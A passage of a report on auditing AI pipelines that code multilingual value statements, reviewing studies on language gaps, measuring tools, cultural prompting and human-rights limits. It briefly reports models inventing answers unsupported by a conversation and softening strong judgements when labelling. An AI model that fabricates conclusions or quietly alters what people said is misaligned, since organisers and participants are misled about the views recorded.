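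Politeness is a bigger problem when organisers compare languages. Suppose the pipeline miscodes 20 of every 100 statements in each of two languages. If participants object to 90 percent of the errors in the first language and 50 percent in the second, the organisers will receive 18 complaints per 100 statements in the first and 10 in the second. The pipeline will look better in the language whose speakers are more reluctant to complain. Organisers can measure this reluctance by including a few deliberately wrong labels, warning participants that they have done so, and counting how many people object in each language.

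Participants should be able to correct their label and the summary of their statement. Organisers should keep the pipeline's label beside the correction, because participants sometimes change their minds and the auditor needs both versions to calculate an error rate. They should also invite a random sample of participants to check theirs, and report how many replied in each language. If only confident readers respond, organisers will learn little about errors in everyone else's labels and summaries.

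### What to report, and when a pipeline fails

An audit report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test, including the model versions and dates, the prompts, the codebook and the question wording in every language. It should also give the origin of the test statements and how many the auditor dropped. It should present results as counts for each language and category, with margins of error and the direction of flips, and list the languages that nobody tested. It should also show whether a second run gave the same output, under a separate heading from whether the output was right.

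Readers also need to know about the human coders whose labels the model is compared against. According to *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), several evaluations of models leave out how the human coders were trained, how they resolved disagreements, or how well they agreed before the comparison. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* recommends describing the coders' language skills, expertise, and the population they represent. A Hindi-speaking coder from Delhi, for example, may misjudge what a villager in Bihar meant.

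The failure threshold should follow from the decision the organisers wrote down at the start. Suppose they will accept a false difference of at most 3 points between languages. If 40 percent of each group hold a value and specificity is equal, the false difference is 0.40 times the difference in sensitivity, so sensitivity can differ by at most 7.5 points.

In the earlier example, sensitivity was 15 points lower in Hindi than in English, but with so few true cases the real difference could be between about 4 and 26 points. That range spans the threshold, so the result is unclear. The organisers should decide in advance how to treat unclear results. Since they are the ones who want to publish the comparison, it seems fair to count such a result as a failure until they have tested more statements.

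The same rule requires the measured flip rate to be well below the threshold. If the organisers allow at most 10 percent and test 384 statements, a measured rate of exactly 10 percent is too high, because the true rate could be 13 percent. They can be confident that the true rate is below the limit only if no more than 26 labels (6.8 percent) flip.

A threshold chosen after seeing the results is much less informative. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* classified nine models using a flip rate of 21 percent, the median of its own sample. The researchers describe their thresholds as illustrative, and using the median does little harm when sorting models into types. But if the median were the pass mark, about half the models would pass however bad they all were. Before the test begins, organisers should publish a dated threshold and what they will do if a language fails. For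 example, they might commit to withholding any comparison involving that language until people have coded its statements by hand.

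## What published checks have found, and how measuring tools mislead

The published tests below may reassure an organiser who can't afford a full audit, but none of them measured how well a model understands contested value statements. Several report results by language, and some of those results are very good. In one test, the measuring tool may have produced most of the result.

### High accuracy on conversations that a model wrote

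The most reassuring figures come from Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. Claude first summarises each conversation in at most two English sentences. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and clusters them, and Claude then names the clusters and sorts them under broader headings.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately its tool of the same name sorts conversations by topic in different languages. Claude wrote 19,476 test conversations on 20 topics, such as financial planning, in 15 languages. The tool put 94 percent of them under the right topic, compared with the 5 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 95.4 percent in English to 92.7 percent in Georgian, so the tool misplaced about 1.6 times as many conversations in Georgian as in English. Chance could explain part of that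 difference, since there were only about 1,300 conversations in each language.

This is good evidence that a model can recognise broad topics in many languages. But Claude wrote each conversation to fit a topic, so the topic should have been obvious in nearly all of them. Accuracy fell to 84 percent on a second set, about subjects such as drug manufacturing and conspiracy theories. Tamkin and colleagues think it fell partly because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations and partly because the categories overlapped. Categories such as "personal choice" and "family responsibility" overlap too. The published accuracy figures by language cover only the first, easier set.

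Claude also wrote the test conversations it sorted, so any misunderstanding could have gone unnoticed. For example, if Claude thinks "Sit with the elders before you decide" is advice about gathering information, it might write that sentence when asked for a statement about gathering information, and would then sort it into the same category. The test would count this as correct, although many native speakers might disagree.

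Staff also compared Claude's summaries with 200 real conversations. They judged 93 percent of the summaries of randomly chosen conversations to be accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations covering several topics left out some of the user's requests. The check produced a single accuracy figure for all languages combined.

Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports no new accuracy test by language, but it describes a problem with test data. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude usually has, and some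 questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations. These errors were hard to catch because, for privacy reasons, nobody could read those conversations.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will answer a question about a conversation even when the conversation contains no answer. In an invented example, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running and concludes that someone who requested book recommendations dislikes it. A consultation that asked Claude which value each participant puts first could get an equally baseless answer about someone who only wanted cheaper internet. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable".

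### Real answers with human labels

Adding such an option may not be enough, because models don't always use it when they should. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, the study of why Germans take part in surveys, tested three models on 5,072 real answers. Two researchers had independently sorted the answers into 22 categories. Their Cohen's kappa (a measure like Fleiss' kappa, but for two raters) was 0.91, so people found the categories clear.

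GPT-4o's average F1 score across the categories was about 0.7. All three models scored around 0.9 for common reasons such as payment, interest and fun, but no more than 0.3 for "other" and "no reason", which were also among the five most common categories. The models used "other" much less often than the human coders did. GPT-4o also failed to give a single label to more than 60 percent of the answers that people had marked "no reason".

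A model that rarely uses "other" will force ideas into the codebook's existing categories when it doesn't cover them, even if "other" is an option. A model that can't handle "no reason" might also misreport people who have no concerns about AI.

Training GPT-4o further on 4,048 human-coded answers raised its average score to 0.87 and brought the share of answers in each category into line with the human results. Few consultations could afford to code that many answers in every language. Mistral NeMo gave exactly the same labels on two runs but did worse than GPT-4o, so consistency was again no guide to accuracy. The test included no English answers, so it can't show whether German lowered the models' scores.

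*Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025) compared GPT-5's performance across languages by checking its labels against human labels on 120 real privacy policies, 30 each in German, French, Italian and English. The researchers finished the instructions before the test and calculated margins of error. For most items, such as whether a policy mentions the right to have data erased, GPT-5 scored above 0.9 in nearly every language.

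The design would suit a consultation well, but the material was easier than a consultation's, because a policy either mentions a right or doesn't, and all four languages have plenty of digital text. Even so, one item had only three or four true cases per language, far too few to measure sensitivity.

### A language gap that depends on the comparison

Psychiatric interviews provide a rare measurement of how far a model's scores miss in different languages. Chen, Horga and Escola (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores in Patients At-Risk for Schizophrenia*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini interview transcripts and had it rate 24 symptoms from 1 to 7. They compared its totals with the scores from separate clinical assessments, which averaged 38. Some interviews were open conversations, while others were semi-structured, with an interviewer who asked about particular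 symptoms. The table shows how far the model's average total was above or below the clinical one:

| | Open interviews | Semi-structured interviews |
|---|---|---|
| English | -10.4 | -1.3 |
| Korean | -6.9 | -2.3 |
| Spanish | -4.8 | +0.8 |

In open interviews, the model underestimated symptoms most for English speakers. The semi-structured interviews show no clear difference between languages, but the Spanish and Korean figures each have a margin of error of more than three points, so a real gap of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Comparing the Spanish and Korean figures for open interviews with the English figure for semi-structured ones would make it seem that the model underestimates symptoms more in Spanish and Korean.

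Even the comparison of open interviews may not show an effect of language. The lowest possible total is 24, so the model can't underestimate mild symptoms by much. If the Spanish-speaking patients had milder symptoms than the English-speaking ones, the model's error would tend to be smaller for them.

The type of interview made more difference than the language. Chen and colleagues suggest that patients in open interviews often didn't mention anxiety or guilt because nobody had asked, and the model then rated those symptoms too low. A model can make the same mistake in a consultation if it assumes that participants who never mentioned their families don't value them. Organisers who want to compare languages therefore need to use the same type of interview in each.

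The choice of agreement measure can also hide an error. Chen and colleagues counted two ratings of a symptom as agreeing if they differed by no more than one point. By this measure, the model did better on open English interviews (0.88) than on semi-structured ones (0.84), even though its totals for the open interviews were about 10.4 points too low. Spread across 24 symptoms, that error is less than half a point per symptom, so most ratings still counted as agreeing.

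Anthropic used a similar scale, from 1 to 7, to rate sentiment toward AI in its interviews with Claude users. If a model scored every Korean answer one point too low, a check that allowed a one-point difference would still show perfect agreement. But everyone who should have scored 5 would get a 4 and be left out of the share Anthropic reported as scoring 5 or higher.

### When gaps in opposite directions cancel out

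In *Camellia*, Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025) tested whether models handle local and Western references equally well. They took paragraphs based on social media posts in nine Asian languages and inserted either a local or a Western item, such as a dish, name or city. Four open models then had to find the item. Only the item changed, so any difference in accuracy should come from it. The researchers also ran the test on English translations.

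The table shows how much more accurate Qwen2.5 was with local items than with Western ones, in percentage points. A negative number means it did better with Western items.

| Language of the original | In that language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.4 | -2.8 |
| Japanese | 18.9 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 16.5 | -2.5 |
| Vietnamese | -14.3 | -3.6 |
| Urdu | -5.0 | 12.2 |
| Hindi | 3.6 | 10.7 |
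| Average | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The Japanese and Korean gaps are large in one direction and the Vietnamese gap is large in the other, so they partly cancel out and the averages show almost no effect of language. Ignoring direction, the median gap across all four models and these six languages was about 8 points in the Asian languages and 3 in English.

In most of the Asian languages the models did better with local items, so a simple preference for Western things doesn't explain these results. The smaller gaps in English show that the models treated local and Western items more equally in that language. This doesn't show that they understood the paragraphs better, so the smaller gaps don't mean that organisers should translate everything first.

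In another test, the models judged whether a sentence was positive, negative or neutral, which shouldn't depend on the item inserted. Llama and Gemma tended to associate Western items with negative sentiment, while Qwen often associated Asian ones with positive sentiment, especially in Indian languages. Two participants who felt the same about AI could therefore get different sentiment scores because one mentioned a local dish and the other a Western one. Stronger models now available may do this less. Finding the name of a dish is also much easier than working out what someone thinks they owe their parents, so the gaps may differ in size for value statements.

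### An English-only tool for Indian stories

In August 2026, Rathore (2026), in *Which India Survives Translation?*, reported that models are less faithful to Indian storytelling traditions when people prompt them in Indian languages. Claude Sonnet and Gemini wrote 54 short stories based on an epic from Rajasthan, classical Tamil poetry and Bengali folk tales. A third of the prompts were in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, and the rest were in English. Rathore used embeddings to compare each story with authentic texts from the same tradition, in English translation:

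| Tradition | Similarity with English prompts | Similarity with regional-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rajasthani | 0.730 | 0.468 |
| Tamil | 0.616 | 0.504 |
| Bengali | 0.665 | 0.393 |

The drop could come largely from the measuring tool. The embedding model was all-mpnet-base-v2, whose documentation, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, lists English as its only language. A perfect retelling in Bengali could score low because the model handles Bengali poorly. Rathore acknowledges that comparing regional-language stories with English references probably exaggerates the drop.

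Name matches and a length limit could make the problem worse. The English prompts for the Rajasthani stories included names such as "Pabuji", the epic's hero, which also appear in the reference texts, and Rathore suspects that these matches raised the scores. The same name in Hindi script would not produce the same match. By default, the tool also ignores everything after the first 384 pieces of a text. A 200-word English story would usually fit. But if the tool split a Hindi story of 200 five-letter words into single letters, the story would have 1,000 pieces, and the tool would process less than two-fifths of it.

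Rathore's numbers therefore can't show whether the regional-language stories were less faithful. A simple control would be to run authentic Bengali tales through the tool and compare them with the same English references. If the originals also scored about 0.39, the tool alone could explain the Bengali result. Each regional-language average also comes from only six stories, and Rathore ran no significance tests.

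Clio uses the same embedding model without this problem, because the model processes only Claude's English summaries. Any loss of meaning would happen earlier, when Claude writes the summaries. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models* also lists multilingual embedding models, including one trained on more than 50 languages and another, LaBSE, that supports 109. But LaBSE works less well for measuring the similarity of sentences that aren't translations of each other, and clustering value statements requires such comparisons.

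### Common traps and how to check for them

These problems can make a pipeline look better or worse than it is. Organisers can check for most of them with a small sample:

| Trap | A quick check |
|---|---|
| The measuring tool works only in English | Run originals and good translations through it and see whether matching pairs score highest |
| A model wrote the test data, or the data come from another setting | Repeat the test on a random sample of participants' own answers |
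| A model judges output from its own family | Have native speakers judge a sample without seeing the model's verdicts |
| An average hides small languages or opposite errors | List the score, the direction of error and the number of statements for each language |
| Languages differ in the type of interview or question | Compare only answers collected in the same way |
| The agreement measure ignores small errors | Calculate the average error in each language, keeping plus and minus signs |
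| The model has to find something in every statement | Include statements where "none" is the right answer and count how often the model says so |

Suppliers may quote a single accuracy figure, which can hide poor results in languages with few statements. Suppose a consultation has 10,000 statements, 200 of them in Yoruba. If a model sorts 95 percent of the other statements correctly but only 60 percent of the Yoruba ones, its overall accuracy is 94.3 percent. Raising Yoruba accuracy to 95 percent would add only 0.7 points to the overall figure, so a supplier judged only on that figure has little reason to improve the model's Yoruba results.

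## Reducing the skew, and how far to go

An organiser who finds that a pipeline works badly in Yoruba can change the codebook, the people, the prompts or the model. Researchers have tested few of these remedies on value statements. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of text, or from surveys that models answered.

### Codebooks that begin in each language

If a codebook lacks a category, every statement that belongs there will be recast to fit another, so organisers should look for missing categories before sorting starts. Native speakers of each language can read a sample of its statements and propose categories without seeing the other groups' lists. The groups then exchange example statements and merge two categories only if each group would file the other's examples under its own category. The groups' "privacy" categories, for example, will probably merge easily. A category found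 in only one language stays in the codebook.

*FAIR*, the study of programming contests, includes a case where merging terms was safe. During an interview in Mandarin, a researcher from mainland China and a contestant from Taiwan used different terms for a binary heap, a way of organising data. The team recorded the standard English term in the codebook, which lost no meaning because both Mandarin terms meant exactly the same thing. *Lihaz* and "respect" have different meanings, so merging them to keep the codebook tidy would recast one as the other.

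Allowing several labels per statement prevents another kind of loss. "I want AI to help me earn enough that my parents can stop working" can count as both financial independence and duty to family. In the earlier example of two regions, Region 1 would then show 15 percent for financial independence and 9 percent for duty to family, and people who need money would still count toward the financial total.

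*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* shows that models can work with such codebooks. Some questions allowed several codes, and a program checked that the models had not combined codes that the codebook kept separate. Typed non-answers such as "NA" went into an "Uncodable" category. A consultation also needs a separate category for statements that make sense but fit nowhere, because a growing number of them shows that the codebook is incomplete.

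If two people per language each read 200 statements, at two minutes per statement and $40 an hour, the reading costs about $530 per language, or $37,000 for 70 languages. Meetings to merge the lists would add to the cost, and they could undo the benefit if everyone has to argue in English. A longer codebook also has more overlapping categories, which makes sorting harder for both models and people. No published study seems to have compared a codebook built this way with an English one on the same statements, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

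### Leaving interpretation to people

*FAIR* interviewed 37 people and surveyed 207 contestants, and used GPT-4o on the answers only for translation. The prompt prohibited summarising, rewriting or expanding anything. Bilingual team members reviewed the translations. People did all the coding and could consult the original wording of key excerpts.

This shows that a small team can restrict a model to translation. It doesn't show that the results were more faithful, because nobody coded the same answers another way for comparison. The workload was also light, since only about 17 percent of the long written answers contained non-English text. And the team rewrote translated quotations in its own academic English, which could remove hesitation or bluntness that survived translation.

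Printing the original beside each quotation would let readers check the translation. Storing the original with every translation and label costs almost nothing, but people's own words can identify them, especially in a small language community. Organisers therefore need consent to publish originals, or they can restrict access to analysts. Originals only help if someone reads them, so a native speaker should check every statement the organisers quote and a random sample of the rest.

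Native-speaking analysts can also sort the original statements. In Pew's comparison, they did only slightly better overall than staff who read Google's translations, but much better in Greek and Korean. Having two analysts sort 10,000 statements in one language would cost about $27,000 at the same speed and wage.

Organisers can save money by using human annotators only for the difficult statements. According to *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), models disagreed with human annotators mostly where the annotators disagreed with one another. The researchers had expected to find bias toward particular demographic groups but found none that was consistent or substantial. This is mildly reassuring, though a result about demographic groups in an annotation dataset may not hold for the language groups in a consultation.

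A model could label each statement twice, once in the original language and once in translation, and people could review the statements whose labels differ. If 15 percent differ, the cost for 10,000 statements falls to about $4,000. But if the model wrongly filed both versions of "Sit with the elders before you decide" under personal choice, this method would miss the error, so people still need to check a random sample of the statements whose labels agree.

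### Results for each language before the total

Suppose a consultation asks whether the family should share in career decisions:

| Language | Participants | Say yes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6,000 | 30% |
| Hindi | 3,000 | 60% |
| Yoruba | 1,000 | 80% |

Pooling everyone gives 44 percent, while averaging the three languages equally gives 57 percent. The first figure describes the people who took part, and the second gives each language community the same weight. Neither is wrong, but the choice between them determines whether there is a majority, so organisers should choose the rule before they see the results. They should also publish the results for each language separately. Keeping them separate also lets organisers correct each language's result with its own error rates before combining them.

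Reporting results separately by language takes little work, but language is a poor stand-in for culture. The English row might combine Nigerians, Indians and Americans who disagree with one another. Results for small groups are also imprecise. If only 30 Yoruba speakers took part, the 80 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Separate results also don't correct the errors of a model that misreads Yoruba.

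### Telling the model which culture to consider

Cultural prompting is much cheaper, since it adds only a sentence to the prompt. Tao and colleagues told models that they were an average person born and living in a named country, then measured how close their survey answers came to that country's position on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The prompt reduced the distance for 71 percent of countries and territories with GPT-4o, 78 percent with GPT-4 and 81 percent with GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, but the average hides some large failures:

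| | Distance with no country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's ordinary answers already resembled those of Finns, and asking it to answer as a Finn moved it away from them.

Results for newer models are also mixed. Luther and Brown found that naming the country in the prompt brought seven of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closer to the six countries overall, but moved Llama 3.1 farther away. When the prompt named France, the models' combined distance from France rose by 14 percent, and all eight were closer to the United States than to France.

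Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, tested ten models with 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Naming a culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to that culture's values than asking in the local language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Neither method removed the models' bias toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

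Some measured improvements may not hold if the prompt changes, because a model's position on the map also shifts with the prompt's tone. The shift varied widely in size among the models Nguyen and Ahmad tested, and for one model it never exceeded 0.11 units. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings of the prompt, which makes their overall result more reliable than one from a single wording.

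Two studies from September 2026 seem to conflict on how a model responds when given the country. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, then compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 people. On average, the estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the ratings did.

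The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the models' estimates and the survey ratings was 0.23 to 0.33, though it was much higher for kissing and flirting. Prompting in local languages helped modestly. The survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries when prompted in either English or Arabic.

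In *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026), cultural prompting exaggerated differences between countries. Four open models each simulated 300 people per country answering questions about values or personality. Depending on the model and survey, the simulated countries differed 1.8 to 5 times as much as the real ones. Detailed invented biographies made the countries too similar, perhaps because the researchers drew the biographical details without regard to country.

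The two results can both be true because Eriksson and colleagues asked for averages, while Chae and colleagues compared the full spread of answers. Suppose answers on a ten-point scale average 4 in one country and 7 in another, and people in both countries use the whole scale. A model that always answers 5 for the first country and 6 for the second reduces the gap between the averages from three points to one. But it also removes all the overlap between the two countries' answers, so a comparison of the full spreads will show two completely different populations.

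The missing overlap matters more in a consultation, because a pipeline processes one person's input at a time. A model that treats all Jordanians as if they would answer alike is likely to misinterpret those who disagree with the majority, and a consultation should include their views too.

Steering a model on one value can also change how it handles another. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) used prompts, direct changes to the models' internal calculations, or both to push three open models along one axis of the cultural map, and the models moved along the other axis as well. The same two sets of values are correlated in human surveys, so the link isn't simply an error. But a model that has learned it might predict that a devout participant will put family security before personal freedom, and misread a devout mother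 who wants her daughter to choose her own career.

There is less evidence about prompts that name a group when the model is labeling other people's texts. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* concludes that the small gains in accuracy from these prompts probably don't justify the risk of stereotyping. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained models to predict how individual people would judge a text. The models learned little from demographic details, but did much better when they could learn a specific annotator's habits.

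Giving the model the participant's country as background seems safer than telling it to think like someone from there. The prompt could add that the participant may disagree with most people in that country. Organisers can then sort a sample of statements with and without the country in the prompt, and have native speakers read every statement whose label changes. The country is helping if most changes are improvements, but organisers should remove it if most changes move statements toward the national stereotype.

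### Regional and national models

A model built in India may not handle Indian answers better than a global one. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian languages with six global ones. On the cultural map, with no special prompt, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was. On 94 opinion questions that divide Indians and Americans, no model leaned reliably toward India.

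Local training didn't reliably add local knowledge either. Four of the Indian models were modified versions of global ones, so the researchers could compare scores on 46 questions about Indian culture before and after the local training:

| Global model | Indian version | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
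| Mistral 3.1 | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

The Indian models had at most 24 billion parameters, and larger ones trained on Indian text from the start might do better. The researchers blame a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially for pretraining. Models could also be trained on survey answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review, describes CultureLLM, which was fine-tuned for nine cultures on material based on 50 World Values Survey items. It outperformed GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro by about 8 to 9 percent on cultural alignment. But if a model is used to sort statements, training it on typical national answers could make stereotyping worse.

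The evidence on Chinese models is mixed. Haslett and colleagues found that they lean American. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives, but comparing one model from each country can't show that country of origin caused the difference. *Faithful or evasive?* cites an evaluation in which models' values grouped more by how developers had aligned them than by country.

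None of these comparisons had a regional model sort participants' value statements, and no published study seems to have done so. *Faithful or evasive?* comes fairly close, because it examines how Chinese and American models translate Chinese political texts. But those texts are official documents, which are very different from a participant's remark about elders.

The results don't rule out regional models either. A model that gives American opinions could still understand colloquial Hindi better than other models do, and comprehension matters more than opinions for sorting. However, most models in *Fluent but Foreign* followed instructions poorly in Hindi, so organisers might have to write the codebook in English anyway. An organiser should audit a regional model in the same way as any other, and pay to run it only if it does better in the languages where the current model is weak.

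### Values that conflict with human rights

A more accurate pipeline will sometimes report views that its organisers reject. In one survey question used in *Fluent but Foreign*, 53 percent of Indians said military rule would be a very or somewhat good way to govern their country. The model Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent. Organisers might prefer a pipeline whose output was closer to Sarvam-M's answer than to the Indian public's, but it would misreport what people said.

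Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, examined whether models that are less WEIRD are also more likely to conflict with human rights. Five models answered World Values Survey questions. The researchers ranked countries by how closely each model matched their people, and checked whether more Western or democratic countries ranked higher. Three other copies of language models then voted on whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of a regional charter:

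| | Correlation with being Western | Correlation with democracy | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, Southeast Asian declaration | Violations, Arab charter | Violations, African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
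| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to produce violations. Their table supports this only in comparison with GPT-4, and the differences are in percentage points. GPT-3.5 had the strongest Western and democratic leanings, yet it was almost level with Qwen on the Universal Declaration and did worse than BLOOM on all three regional documents. The survey has roughly 280 questions, so even the gap between GPT-4 and BLOOM is only about ten answers. GPT-4's lower violation rate may simply be due to better safety training.

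Some of the violations are troubling. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who can't father children isn't a real man. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, so the more WEIRD models gave such answers too. Other violations describe an abuse without endorsing it. Asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in their country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM chose "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

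A consultation needs the same distinction between reporting a view and recommending it. It can accurately report that 12 percent of participants said a husband should decide whether his wife may use AI, whatever the organisers think of that view, without recommending that AI systems ask the husband first. The study by Zhou and colleagues is about answers that models give in their own voice, so it can't show that faithfully recording less WEIRD views violates anyone's rights.

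Some people think a pipeline should record every view, however objectionable. They argue that a consultation is meant to find out what people think, and that nobody authorized the model to quietly drop or soften some of the answers. Women's groups in the country concerned might especially want an accurate count of the people who would let husbands decide. The main objection is that readers could take a published percentage as a mandate, and developers might train a model on it. Some people may also have been unable to speak freely. If wives answered with their husbands in the room, even an accurate record of their answers would misrepresent their views.

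Others agree that every view should be recorded but would apply human rights when organisers decide what to do with the results. The organisers would publish the 12 percent and explain that they won't act on the proposal because it conflicts with equality between men and women. This works only if the pipeline sorts views accurately. If it files the husband's veto under "family involvement", the proposal looks harmless and may pass the rights check.

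Zhou and colleagues suggest building human rights principles into the model through Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. They expect this to resolve only part of the tension. Such training may suit a chatbot that gives advice, but in a model that sorts statements it could encourage the softening that *Two Wrongs, No Right* found when models labelled strong political judgements. Organisers who want a rights limit should therefore test whether the training changes how the model labels objectionable statements.

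A rights limit also needs someone to interpret it. The two researchers who checked a sample of 150 answers agreed on 88 percent of them. They differed, for example, over whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference. Critics can add that much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. Defenders can reply that the later regional charters also include commitments to dignity and equality, although the African one gives more weight to collective rights.

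A more sceptical position is that no processing is neutral. Recording values always involves some judging, because someone has already decided what to ask, which categories exist, and whether to count individuals or communities. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that multilingual models can reproduce global inequalities "under the guise of scale and neutrality". They see this as a problem of rights and power that better benchmarks won't solve, and want affected communities to have a say in how developers use their data and how developers are held accountable for harm.

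This is a good reason to let people from each language group help write the questions and the codebook, and to publish the choices they made. But some pipelines are still better than others. Participants can say whether a label matches what they meant, and a pipeline whose labels match for 90 percent of people in every language is better than one that reaches that rate only in English.

For most consultations, it seems best to record everything accurately and apply any rights limit openly afterwards. The organisers should name the charter and the people who will interpret it before they see the results. They should also list each proposal they reject, with its level of support and the reason for rejecting it, so that participants can challenge the decision. Threats and identifying details are an exception, since publishing them could hurt people directly. Organisers can count those statements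 without printing them.
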